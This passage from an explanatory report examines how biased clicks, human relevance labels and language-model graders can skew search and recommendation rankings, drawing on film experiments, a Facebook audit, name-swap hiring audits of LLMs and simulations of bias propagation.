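For the 981 people, the model's lead grew with the lead in the choices, as the theory predicts. The white men's results are harder to explain, because the smallest gap in choices produced the largest gap in rankings. Agan and colleagues argue that a model can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw choices, since it averages over much of the random variation between individual decisions. That may explain why a model shows a clear gap when the choices don't, but not why the model trained on rushed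 choices has a larger gap than the one trained on unrushed choices, even though the men's choices were, if anything, slightly less biased under pressure.

Chance is one possible explanation. The rushed model for the white men learned from about 270 people, who together chose only about 160 films with an out-group recommender. A few different choices could have moved all the out-group films up or down together. The reported standard errors seem to treat each trained model as fixed, which leaves out the variation from training it on a different 270 men. Retraining the models on many random resamples of the participants, or on data with the names shuffled, would show how often a gap of three places arises by chance.

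A trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes two larger film experiments that the researchers have planned, with 1,600 white men each. One keeps the five-minute limit and the other cuts it to one minute, because the researchers don't know how fast people have to go before they start choosing automatically. Each experiment can reliably detect an increase in the gap of 2.1 points or more, the increase the regression found in the original sample of 981. A smaller sample can reliably detect only larger increases, so the original experiments were probably too small to answer the question. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

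### The double penalty

A biased ranking can also change what people choose. Agan and colleagues argue that out-group content faces a "double penalty" because the ranker makes people less likely to see it, and those who do see it are less likely to choose it. The two effects multiply, as examination and attractiveness do in the basic click model.

If a ranker reduces views of out-group posts by 20%, and users click the ones they see 10% less often than equally good own-group posts, the out-group posts get 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% as many clicks. The users' own bias accounts for less than half of this 28% loss.

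To test this, the researchers recruited another 757 white men and put all of them under time pressure. Some saw the films in random order. The others saw them in the order chosen by the model trained on the rushed white men. This model placed own-group recommendations 8.3 places higher, which was about as big an advantage as being in the user's favourite genre. (Agan and colleagues don't explain why the gap was so much larger than the 3.3 places in the earlier test.)

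When films appeared in random order, participants chose the own-group recommendations they saw 0.9 points more often than the out-group ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the model's order, the gap was 3.6 points (4.3 in the regression table). Out-group recommendations made up 19% of the films people saw in the random order and 15% in the model's order. Their share of the films people chose was 18% in the random order and 11% in the model's order.

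The researchers assigned the order at random, so this is good evidence that a biased ranking leads to more biased choices, wherever that bias came from. Position bias is probably the main reason, as people needed only four films and could stop once they had them. The instructions may also have contributed. Participants who got the model's order, unlike the men who got the random order, read that it reflected "what we think you'd like most", which could have made them trust the films at the top.

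### Two algorithms on Facebook

The researchers knew exactly how their laboratory models worked but couldn't inspect Facebook's, so they compared two of its algorithms from the outside. They chose News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Reacting to a post is a small decision that users make many times a day, whereas adding a friend is rarer and matters more.

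In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about adding friends than about using News Feed on all nine measures of deliberation. This was the expected direction, but the differences were fairly small, ranging from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations and averaging 0.22. If haste makes labels biased, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than People You May Know does.

During video calls between March and October 2020, 662 American users logged in to Facebook and shared their screens with an interviewer. They scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds, excluding adverts, and rated how much they wanted to see each one, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). These ratings are stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked about each item. Without telling the users, the interviewer also noted the apparent race of each post's author.

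Among posts that users wanted to see equally, own-group posts ranked 1.19 places higher than out-group posts. This is a small shift in a list of 60, but News Feed followed users' stated preferences only loosely. A post that users wanted to see one standard deviation more ranked only 1.69 places higher, so the own-race advantage was about 70% as large. Davenport reports that own-group posts were up to 25% more likely to be among the top five.

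The users' ratings, however, showed almost no gap between own-group and out-group posts. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that a ranker can learn bias from users who don't consciously want it.

For People You May Know, 436 of the users went through 60 suggested friends in the same way. The researchers found no sign of own-group bias. The estimate favoured the out-group by 0.24 places, and they could rule out an own-group advantage larger than 0.19 places.

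This contrast is less certain for American adults in general. The users were 27 years old on average, two-thirds were women, and about four in ten were Asian. When the researchers reweighted the data to match American adults, the gap in News Feed stayed at 1.19 places. The estimate for People You May Know changed to 0.35 places in favour of users' own group, with a margin of error wide enough to include a gap as large as News Feed's.

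### Hindus and Muslims in India

Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, most of them Hindu or Muslim. They defined the groups by religion, which people's names usually reveal there. When users' stated preferences were equal, News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. In People You May Know, the gap was 0.15 places, which was not statistically significant.

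The number is strikingly similar to the earlier one, even though it comes from another country and concerns a different social division. But the sample was small, and by a rough calculation the difference between the two algorithms falls slightly short of statistical significance. The bias was also less visible in the top ten, where it matters most. Own-religion posts were not detectably more likely to appear there.

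### Preferred, shown and engaged with

To look for a double penalty on Facebook itself, the researchers asked roughly 100 of the American users to open their activity logs, and recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the posts that users had engaged with.

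This looks like bias building up in two steps, from preference to ranking and from ranking to behaviour. Agan and colleagues report that both steps are statistically significant, but the percentages may not be comparable. The paper's other figures imply that own-group posts made up 60.1% of all posts by people in the feeds and about 63% of those in the first ten positions. The 50.5% fits these numbers only if the total includes posts by companies, which seem to have filled about a fifth of the top ten.

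If the 59.9% also includes company posts, users did engage disproportionately with their own group. If it covers only posts by people, they reacted to own-group posts about as often as those posts appeared, and the second penalty disappears. The researchers don't specify which it is. The film experiment is therefore better evidence for the double penalty than the activity logs are. (The gap of 1.19 places doesn't have this problem, because that analysis includes only posts by people.)

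### Could something other than haste explain the gap?

Facebook's ranking may favour close friends, who are often of the user's own race. To check whether relatives explained the own-group advantage, Agan and colleagues asked 120 users how they knew each person who had posted. The advantage among people outside the family was still 1.16 places.

That rules out family ties as the main cause, but not friendship. Someone may comment on everything their best friend posts, including dull posts they would rate 2 out of 7. A ranker that learned from those comments would put the best friend's posts above equally dull posts by an acquaintance. If best friends are more often of the user's own race than acquaintances are, this would produce a racial gap between posts that users rate equally, even if users never reacted to race.

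Friendship could also explain why People You May Know showed no gap. Users have little or no history with people they haven't yet added, so Facebook can't favour suggestions on that basis. Speed and friendship would produce the same results for both algorithms, so the audit can't show which explanation is right. The researchers asked the 120 users to rate how well they knew each person from 1 to 7, which would let them compare posts by equally close friends, but their published analysis separates only family from everyone else.

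The two algorithms also differ in other ways. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and Facebook may use different information for each. Davenport says the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and gives this as the reason for the film studies. Agan and colleagues call the Facebook results "suggestive", which seems right.

Some users may also have overstated their interest in out-group posts to be polite. They rated their friends' posts while a stranger watched, in a year of large protests over racism in the United States. If they did overstate it, News Feed's ranking could have matched what they wanted. The researchers reply that users didn't know what the study was about. When the researchers asked 50 users to guess, none mentioned race. To hide a preference, users would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts.

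Those are good replies, but Agan and colleagues also make a weaker one, that politeness should have distorted the results for People You May Know in the same way. Users there rated how *familiar* each person was, not how much they wanted to add them, and they had little reason to be polite about whether they recognised someone. The different question doesn't undermine the finding of no gap, though, because own-group and out-group suggestions had almost the same average position even before any adjustment.

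The interviewers' judgments of race are a smaller worry. When they guessed the users' own race, they matched the users' answers exactly 85% of the time, and many of the mismatches arose because users had ticked several boxes. Random mistakes would shrink the measured gap. Apparent race may even be the better measure here, since a user scrolling quickly also reacts to how someone looks.

More seriously, the researchers saw only what Facebook displayed. Suppose Facebook subtracts a few points from every out-group post and then shows the 60 posts with the highest scores. Only unusually strong out-group posts make the list, so the gap between in-group and out-group posts is probably smaller within the list than among all the posts Facebook could have shown. The true bias in News Feed may therefore be larger than 1.19 places. For the same reason, an unbiased order among 60 suggested friends doesn't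 show that Facebook chose those 60 without bias.

### Which labels are the quick ones?

The study is still a working paper, and the economics catalogue IDEAS lists no obvious replication among the works that cite it. Other researchers have mostly built on the idea. The theoretical paper *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024) treats the findings as a sign that its framework applies to real platforms. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) extend the argument beyond prejudice. For example, a model trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns the judgments they make in the moment, but its designers want the radiologists' considered opinions.

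If haste does add bias, the behaviour a site uses as its label matters a great deal. In December 2022 Agan and colleagues asked 576 people how carefully they decided on various actions on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Twitter, Amazon, Netflix and Spotify. The answers differed widely between actions on the same site. Yet sites often combine quick and slow actions without accounting for how much thought each takes. TikTok's formula, as *The New York Times* described it in 2021, added up predictions of likes, comments and viewing time, although letting a video run takes much less thought than writing a comment. The researchers suggest that sites could use such differences to estimate and correct the bias.

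However, more deliberate actions aren't always less biased. On the Swiss job site, the ethnic gap appeared in contacts and hardly at all in viewing time, though contacting a jobseeker is surely more deliberate than looking at a profile.

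## Do paid raters and language models put stereotypes into relevance labels?

Paid raters grade documents more slowly and deliberately than users click on them. They follow written instructions and a fixed scale, and they don't have to hire or befriend anyone they grade, so their labels might contain less prejudice than clicks do. But engineers use these labels both to train rankers and to decide which ranker is better, so any prejudice in the labels affects both training and evaluation.

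Suppose pages A and B both deserve a relevance grade of 3, but raters give B a 2 because it is about a woman. Measured against these labels, a ranker that has learned to put A first gets a perfect NDCG of 1. One that puts B first gets 0.91, and one that treats the pages as equals and puts each first half the time averages 0.96. Engineers who compare rankers by NDCG would pick the biased one and think they had improved the search.

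Teams that train on clicks can use relevance grades as a second opinion. Teams that train on the grades as well lose that check.

### Anxious and angry pages

Many researchers train and compare rankers on MS MARCO, a public collection of questions people typed into Bing, paired with texts that human raters marked as relevant. *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2021) looked for gender stereotypes in those texts.

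The researchers first trained a classifier on about 3,700 queries that people had labelled as female, male or neutral. It chose the right label 86% of the time in tests. It labelled 1,405 of 51,827 MS MARCO queries as female, 2,222 as male and the rest as neutral. The researchers kept all the female queries and drew 1,405 at random from each of the other classes. They ran the relevant documents through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as sadness, money and power.

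Documents for female queries contained more words about anxiety and sadness, and documents for male queries contained more about anger, power and achievement. Positive emotions were about equally common in all three classes. The paper presents these results as charts, without significance tests.

Some of the differences don't fit the usual stereotypes. Documents for female queries had more words about reasoning, such as words for causes and certainty, while documents for male queries had more words about affiliation, or belonging with other people. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that relevant documents shouldn't differ by the gender of the query, whatever the reason. That standard is very demanding because it would rule out even differences that come from the topic, such as pages about postnatal depression being sadder than pages about beard trimmers.

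The classifier's mistakes add some noise. If it had wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral queries as female, those mislabelled queries would make up about a third of the female class. The actual share is probably smaller, since the documents for female queries mostly contained female words. Such mistakes would also tend to hide differences rather than create them.

The study shows a pattern in the labelled data, but it doesn't show that raters caused it. The pattern could also come from the queries, which cover different topics, or from the documents, which other people wrote. If questions about women more often concern illness or worry, an unprejudiced rater would still more often mark pages with an anxious tone as relevant to them. Testing the raters would mean comparing the pages they accepted with the pages they rejected for the same query, because if the rejected pages were just as anxious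 in tone, the raters didn't add to the pattern.

A ranker may learn the pattern whoever caused it, which is why other researchers have tried retraining rankers on rebalanced judgments.

### The same page about a man or a woman

A more direct way to test raters is to change only the gender in a document. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset for this purpose, with 118 gender-neutral queries on seven topics, including careers, child care and appearance. Each query comes with one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a female, a male and a neutral version, which makes 708 versions in total.

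The researchers took most of the documents from Google results and swapped words such as "mother", "father" and "parent" to make female, male and neutral versions. For the query "how to become ceo", the relevant page is titled "What enables some women to become CEOs?" in one version, with "men" or "people" replacing "women" in the others. Two reviewers checked the documents and judged which gender people would stereotypically expect for each query. They recorded an expectation only when they agreed. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset is small and reflects Western stereotypes, and that its author and both reviewers were women. Other researchers can use these documents to test rankers.

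In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (2022), the same group showed Mechanical Turk workers the female and male versions for six queries. Fifty workers graded each version from 0 to 3. The table gives the average grades.

| Query | Expected gender | Relevant page: female / male version | Irrelevant page: female / male version |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is considered plus size | Female | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
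| when do babies start eating whole food | Female | 1.74 / 1.64 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| how to easily clean at home | Female | 2.10 / 1.76 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| how to become ceo | Male | 1.62 / 1.74 | 0.44 / 0.70 |
| what is the IQ of a gifted person | Male | 1.70 / 1.88 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| how to build muscles | Male | 1.38 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.30 |

For five of the six relevant pages, the version that matched the stereotype got the higher grade, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The cleaning page came closest, with a p-value of 0.053. With 50 graders per version, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.45 points or more, so it would have missed a moderate bias. Across all six relevant pages, the stereotyped version led by 0.13 points, which is borderline significant by a rough calculation that treats all the grades as independent.

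Awkward wording may be another, simpler cause of the gap on the cleaning page. According to *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, the female version mentioned a "Housewife" and the male version a "Houseman". Hardly anyone uses "Houseman", so the word may have led workers to rate that version lower.

The only significant difference (p = 0.048) was on an irrelevant page and went against the stereotype. For the plus-size query, workers gave a higher grade to a page about underweight men than to the same page about underweight women. One significant result in twelve comparisons isn't surprising, because the chance of getting at least one would be nearly half even if there were no real differences.

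Among the irrelevant pages, the male version got the higher grade for all six queries, whatever the stereotype, by an average of 0.22 points. The same rough calculation suggests this is unlikely to be chance. Workers may treat a page about men as a slightly better answer to a neutral question, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and six pages are very few.

The researchers also recruited ten women and ten men to grade the pages for two of the queries. They found no sign that the rater's gender mattered, but groups of ten are much too small to rule it out. In the introduction, they call the influence of female stereotypes significant, but in the discussion they say, more accurately, that the experiment can't support reliable conclusions.

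Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because swapping the gender can change how useful a page is. A woman who wants to be a CEO may get more from the page about women, and clothing sizes differ between men and women. Having workers grade the neutral versions too would have shown whether they marked one gender up or the other down.

### Judging pictures

Stereotypes had a clearer effect on how people judged image results. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found that people rated results more highly when the results matched the stereotype for a career. If paid raters do the same, they will grade a page of pictures in which nearly every nurse is a woman higher than a more mixed page.

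Some of this may be a preference for accuracy, since most nurses are women. But Kay and colleagues also found that the search results exaggerated stereotypes, and that changing the mix of men and women in the results changed people's beliefs about who does the job. A rater's idea of a realistic page may therefore come partly from earlier search results.

The researchers compared the share of women in Google's results for 45 occupations with the actual share in each job, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The results showed slightly too few women on average and clearly too few for some jobs, including CEO. The searches were run in July 2013, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), so they are weak evidence about Google today. The finding about people's ratings is less likely to be out of date.

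Raters' own attitudes may also affect their labels. Krieg and colleagues summarise a 2018 experiment by Otterbacher and colleagues that measured participants' benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection. Those who scored higher were less likely to notice and report that a set of image results was gender-biased. The participants were looking for bias rather than grading relevance, but relevance raters who don't notice that a page of results is skewed can't mark it down for that.

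### How a language model becomes a rater

Companies use language models to grade search results mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, grades results on a five-level scale. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that the company had so few human grades that it could detect only large changes in search quality. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) describes how Pinterest also uses models that process images.

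*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses language models to grade relevance in job search and people search. Product experts write a grading policy and grade a few hundred examples by hand. A large OpenAI model grades the same examples, and the team studies each disagreement and revises the policy or corrects the examples. A smaller model then learns from 312,000 grades, most or all of them from the large model, and produces tens of millions of new grades a day, each for less than a hundredth of the cost of the cheapest human grade.

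The team measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For people search, the large model's agreement with the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.77, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.83. The initial rise to 0.71 came from correcting the experts' grades where they had differed from the model's and the experts decided the model was right, often because it had found something deep in a profile that they had overlooked.

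LinkedIn's engineers use the smaller model's grades to train the live ranker, to reject weak versions before launch, and to score experiments on real users. They also treat those grades as the correct answers when they report that the live ranker has an NDCG of 0.968. If the smaller model's grades favored one group, a ranker that favored the same group would get a higher NDCG.

A model could agree well with experts and still have such a preference, because it could share their stereotypes. Kappa is also computed over all the examples, so a penalty that affects only a small group barely changes it. Le and colleagues report agreement and costs but don't compare grades by gender or race.

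The model sees people's names. In one example, someone searches for "James Dutton, Utah", and the model finds a James Dutton who lives just across the border in Wyoming, giving him 4 for the name and 3 for the location. The model needs the name for a search like this, but not for a search for a mortgage adviser. However, it grades job title, location and other attributes separately, and a formula combines the grades, so a general impression of the person probably has less influence than it would on a single overall grade.

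Researchers disagree about how well language models judge relevance. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that models often agree with human raters almost as much as the raters agree with each other. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), researchers asked models to highlight the passages that made a document relevant, and concluded that models can reduce the human work but not replace people.

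In papers on relevance labels, "bias" often refers to something other than social stereotypes. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), for example, looks at the kinds of query on which models and people disagree, such as those where a model applies a definition too rigidly.

### Names on CVs

The closest evidence on social bias comes from hiring, where researchers have run the fictitious-CV experiment on language models instead of employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real job adverts and answer yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. There were 24,024 pairs of applicants, and the two applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one.

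GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, accepted white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. An earlier field experiment with large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

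Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias when they later trained the models to behave well, but they didn't test this. If they're right, a company that replaced its grading model could change which group gets lower labels, even with the same candidates and grading instructions. A correction for the old model's bias could then make the new model's bias worse.

Other audits have found mixed results. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb gave four models 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six formats, including yes or no, a score, and a choice between two candidates. They found little or no bias from names that signal race, ethnicity or Indian caste. However, they cite a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models scored candidates with women's names higher, and those with Black men's names lower, when qualifications were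 comparable. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 model versions and found that newer ones matched people to jobs better but still had some implicit biases.

The format of the question may explain some of the disagreement. When Roy and colleagues showed a model two CVs together, the order of the CVs changed which one it chose. Auditors who don't vary the order could mistake this effect for a preference between groups, or miss a small preference because of it.

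None of these audits used relevance grades. Deciding whether someone deserves an interview involves judging the whole person, which leaves more room for interpretation than deciding whether a profile matches "nurse, Chicago". Names may therefore have a larger effect in the hiring audits than in search, but testing this would require an audit of search grades.

### Authors, dialects and tastes

When language models judge text, the author's gender seems to matter less than other facts about the author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added labels about the author to answers and stories. Labels about age and education systematically affected the models' verdicts, while gender labels did not. In the most extreme case, describing the author as educated shifted 74% of one model's verdicts. The models' explanations almost never mentioned age, so they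 are a poor way to check for bias.

Dialect can affect a model's judgment without any label. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers train on human preferences and use to score a chatbot's answers. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on those in mainstream white English, and often scored the African American Language version lower. Comparing texts directly may make this worse, judging by the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). That matters for search because Yu and colleagues got their best rankers by showing the grading model a whole list of documents at once.

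Even without a label or a dialect to go on, a model may prefer subjects or a tone more common in one group's writing. Researchers had models choose 10 posts from pools of 100 by Twitter users whose demographics were known. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that the models' content preferences led to unequal results for different groups. Some groups were very small (only 17 users were Asian), so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. A name-swap audit can't detect this inequality, because it changes only the name, not the text. The inequality is also harder to call unfair, since a site might want a model to prefer calm, well-argued posts.

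Language models reproduce some groups' opinions better than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with human raters on subjective tasks such as judging whether a text is offensive. The models' answers were closest to those of white, college-educated raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group moved its answers further from that group's real ones, so a company can't easily replace a diverse panel of raters by changing the instructions. Relevance is less subjective than offensiveness, but relevance labels still depend on what the rater thinks the searcher wants.

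The few studies that do concern search mostly measure which groups rank near the top. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey, describes a test by Wang and colleagues in which models ranked documents and also chose between one from a protected group and one from outside it. The survey concludes that the models had subtle biases in favour of some protected groups. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) compares six ranking models and finds that those that reason before answering are no more or less fair than the others. The models did worst at giving fair exposure to different parts of the world, which may be due to a lack of documents from some regions rather than prejudice in the models.

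### Does the ranker inherit it?

No published study seems to have tested whether a ranker trained on a language model's grades inherits social bias from them. Yu and colleagues trained rankers on such grades for about 2.6 million query-document pairs, but they measured accuracy, not how the rankers treated social groups.

A ranker probably inherits some of its grading model's preferences. LinkedIn's live ranker, for example, agrees with its grading model at a kappa of 0.77. But a ranker can copy a preference about a group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to that group. Borisyuk and colleagues summarize each member's profile before passing it to the ranker. If the summary leaves out the name, the ranker can't learn a penalty for the name itself, though it could still learn one for a school or language that is more common in the group.

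To test whether a bias shrinks or grows as one model learns from another, researchers could swap names in a few thousand profiles and measure the resulting gap in the large model's grades, the smaller model's grades, and the final ranking.

If the bias does carry over, collecting more grades from the same model won't remove it. Human raters have different prejudices, which may partly cancel out when many people grade the same kinds of pages, but a single model applies the same bias every time. Borisyuk and colleagues increased their training data for job search from 200,000 graded pairs to 8 million, which reduces random errors in what the ranker learns but doesn't reduce any systematic bias in the grades.

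## How does training turn biased labels into biased rankings?

A ranker that learns a small bias from its labels can produce a list much more skewed than the labels, or one that the bias barely affects. The result depends mostly on how close the candidates' scores are and on what information the model has about them.

### A discount that changes the order

In the model that Vardasbi and colleagues use, the group propensity reduces an item's attractiveness, its chance of a click once someone has looked at it:

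attractiveness = β × relevance

In this model, a candidate's attractiveness is their relevance multiplied by β, which is below 1 for the group that users undervalue and 1 for the other group. If β is 0.8 for women, a woman with a relevance of 0.75 has an attractiveness of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. A man with a relevance of 0.65 has an attractiveness of 0.65. She is the better candidate, but a ranker that predicts clicks perfectly will put her below him.

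This reversal happens whenever the woman is better by a factor of less than 1/β. With a β of 0.8, she has to be more than 25% better than a man to rank above him. With the average gap on the Swiss job site, an immigrant would have to be about 7% better than a Swiss candidate. The order among women doesn't change, because all their scores shrink by the same factor, so an engineer who checks the rankings of women and men separately won't detect the bias.

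Vardasbi and colleagues also calculate how many good candidates fall below the hiring threshold in a simple case. Suppose relevance scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone above 0.5 is good enough to hire. After the discount, a woman needs a true score of at least 0.5/β to stay above the threshold. The share of good women who score that high is 2 − 1/β, which is 75% when β is 0.8, 33% when β is 0.6, and zero when β is 0.5 or lower.

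The formula assumes the same proportional discount for outstanding and ordinary candidates. If recruiters ignore a foreign name on an outstanding CV but penalize it on an average one, the top of the list will be fairer than the formula predicts and the middle less fair. The discount can also vary between queries, as it did for gender on the Swiss site.

### Past clicks and proxies

For common queries, a site may have enough clicks to rank each item by its own click history, so any bias in those clicks directly biases the ranking. Past click rates in LinkedIn's recruiter search had a similar effect, because a ranker that uses them counts recruiters' earlier treatment of a candidate as if it were a qualification.

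New candidates have no clicks, and rare queries have too few. In both cases, a ranker has to generalise from other candidates' features, such as job titles and skills. Vardasbi and colleagues show that training on biased labels amounts to maximising a distorted measure of quality, in which a relevant item from the undervalued group counts only β times as much. If women are the undervalued group and β is 0.8, ranking a relevant woman first adds 0.8 to the measure, while ranking an equally relevant man first adds 1. If the features reveal who is a woman, the model can increase the measure by ranking men higher.

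Deleting the gender field does not prevent biased rankings if other features are proxies, meaning that they correlate with gender closely enough to stand in for it. Lal, Geyik and Kenthapadi (2020), working at LinkedIn, demonstrated this with simulated candidates and users in *Fairness-Aware Online Personalization*.

The 12,000 simulated candidates were split equally between two groups, and each candidate had three scores. The first score was unrelated to group. The second averaged 0.65 in the privileged group and 0.35 in the other, and the third had the reverse averages. A fair user gave the second and third scores equal weight, so the two groups were equally likely to qualify. A biased user usually did the same, but sometimes ignored the scores, accepting anyone from the privileged group and rejecting anyone else.

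Although the model was never given a candidate's group, subtracting the third score from the second reveals it about 96% of the time, given the spreads that Lal and colleagues chose. A simple linear model can do this subtraction by raising one weight and lowering the other.

The model started out fair because it had learned from 1,000 fairly labelled candidates. It then showed a biased user the highest-scoring remaining candidate, adjusted its weights based on the user's response, and repeated this 1,000 times. By the end, it ranked the privileged group too high, and the skew was larger when the user had acted on prejudice more often.

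The model's precision, the share of its top candidates the user accepts, rose to nearly 100%. The fair model it started from scored much lower with very biased users.

Real recruiters are probably less crude than this, and Lal and colleagues chose proxies that reveal the group almost perfectly. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how strong it is on a real site. Large sites do have plenty of possible proxies, though. Agan and colleagues point out that the rich data behind commercial rankers make it easy to infer someone's race.

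Deleting gendered words from text has had mixed results. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) reports a pilot study in which deleting these words from queries and documents did not make the search results more balanced. It also cites a 2019 study in which deleting them from biographies made a model that predicts people's occupations considerably fairer.

### Other people's prejudice

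Most rankers learn from many users at once. Suppose one of five recruiters contacts women half as often as equally good men, and the other four treat everyone the same. The average β in the pooled clicks is (0.5 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.9. If all five recruiters get the same ranking, a woman has to be 11% better than a man to rank above him, even when the recruiter searching is unbiased. The prejudiced recruiter gets a fairer list than their own clicks would have produced.

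Pooling also spreads bias from one kind of item to another. Users might skip out-group posts about politics but enjoy out-group posts about cooking as much as in-group ones. A model without topic as an input can learn only the average response to out-group posts, so it ranks the cooking posts lower too. Agan and colleagues compare this to stereotyping, because the model scores each post by how people treated similar ones.

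Personalising the ranking protects fair users from other people's prejudice, but it also lets the model learn each prejudiced user's bias more accurately, as in the simulation by Lal and colleagues.

### Why predictions can be more lopsided than clicks

A model's predictions average out much of the randomness in individual choices, as in the film experiments, so any gap between groups has more effect on the ranking.

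Agan and colleagues write an item's click rate as the sum of a base rate, a group gap, a part that the model can predict from the item's features, and a part that it can't. In their example, the gap is 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.01 for the predictable part and 0.05 for the unpredictable part. We can then compare one random item from each group to see which is ahead.

| What the site sorts by | Average lead of the favoured item | Standard deviation of the lead | How often the favoured item is ahead |
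|---|---|---|---|
| Raw click rates | 0.01 | √(2 × (0.01² + 0.05²)) = 0.072 | 55.5% |
| Predictions | 0.01 | √(2 × 0.01²) = 0.014 | 76% |

The average gap is 0.01 in both rows. It decides more of the comparisons in the second row because there is less variation to compete with it. (The example's notation could also mean that 0.01 and 0.05 are variances. In that case, the percentages are only 51% and 53%.)

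The difference is larger at the top of the list, where it matters most. If the two groups are equally large and the scores follow a bell curve, the disfavoured group gets about 40% of the places in the top 5% of the list when the site sorts by raw clicks, and about 10% when it sorts by predictions.

The part that the model can't predict includes both luck and real qualities that none of the features capture, such as being funny. An out-group author who writes very funny posts would do well in raw clicks but would get the same prediction as any similar author from the same group.

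Better features would therefore help. If the standard deviations were swapped, with 0.05 for the predictable part and 0.01 for the rest, the favoured item would be ahead in only 56% of comparisons between predictions. A model with more information about each item can rely less on the group. However, added features can also act as proxies for the group, making the gap easier for the model to learn.

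Sorting can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in rank when scores are close together. Suppose 1,000 candidates have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, and half of them belong to a group whose scores are then lowered by 0.01. A candidate from this group who should be 10th falls behind 50 people from the other group and ranks 60th. With 25 candidates to a page, as in LinkedIn's recruiter search, the candidate moves from the first page to the third. If the scores had been spread between 0 and 1, the same penalty would have moved the candidate down only about five places.

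### A perfect score and an unfair target

Many proposals for fairer rankings use merit-based fairness, a standard under which groups should receive exposure in proportion to their relevance. A site has to estimate that relevance, and if it uses biased clicks, its exposure targets will be wrong. If a group's scores are 20% too low, its target exposure relative to the other group will also be 20% too low.

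Vardasbi and colleagues measured both problems by adding bias to existing datasets. They treated the original scores as the true relevance, multiplied one group's scores by a β of about 0.8 or 0.6 (with random variation between queries), and re-sorted the items. In the table, NDCG compares the new order with the original one. The exposure ratio takes the undervalued group's target exposure relative to the other group's and compares it with its value without bias. A ratio of 1 means no distortion.

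| Data | Groups | NDCG, β = 0.8 | Exposure ratio, β = 0.8 | NDCG, β = 0.6 | Exposure ratio, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens film ratings | US and other films | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| Indian engineering entrance exam | Women and men | 0.989 | 0.80 | 0.970 | 0.60 |
| Yahoo web search | Split by a page feature | 0.987 | 0.82 | 0.885 | 0.64 |
| MSLR web search | Split by a page feature | 0.975 | 0.81 | 0.780 | 0.63 |

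On MovieLens, one group loses a fifth of its relative exposure in the target, while the ranking still gets a perfect NDCG. This is probably because NDCG here covers only the first ten places and doesn't distinguish between items with the same grade. If ten American films and ten foreign ones are all graded excellent, a top ten of only American films gets a full score.

The exam data comes closest to a real hiring problem, since it involves ranking people and includes their actual gender. There, too, a β of 0.8 lowers NDCG by only about 0.01. The groups in the web search data have no social meaning. They come from splitting the pages by a numerical feature, which gave the researchers 32 combinations of group sizes and average relevance to test.

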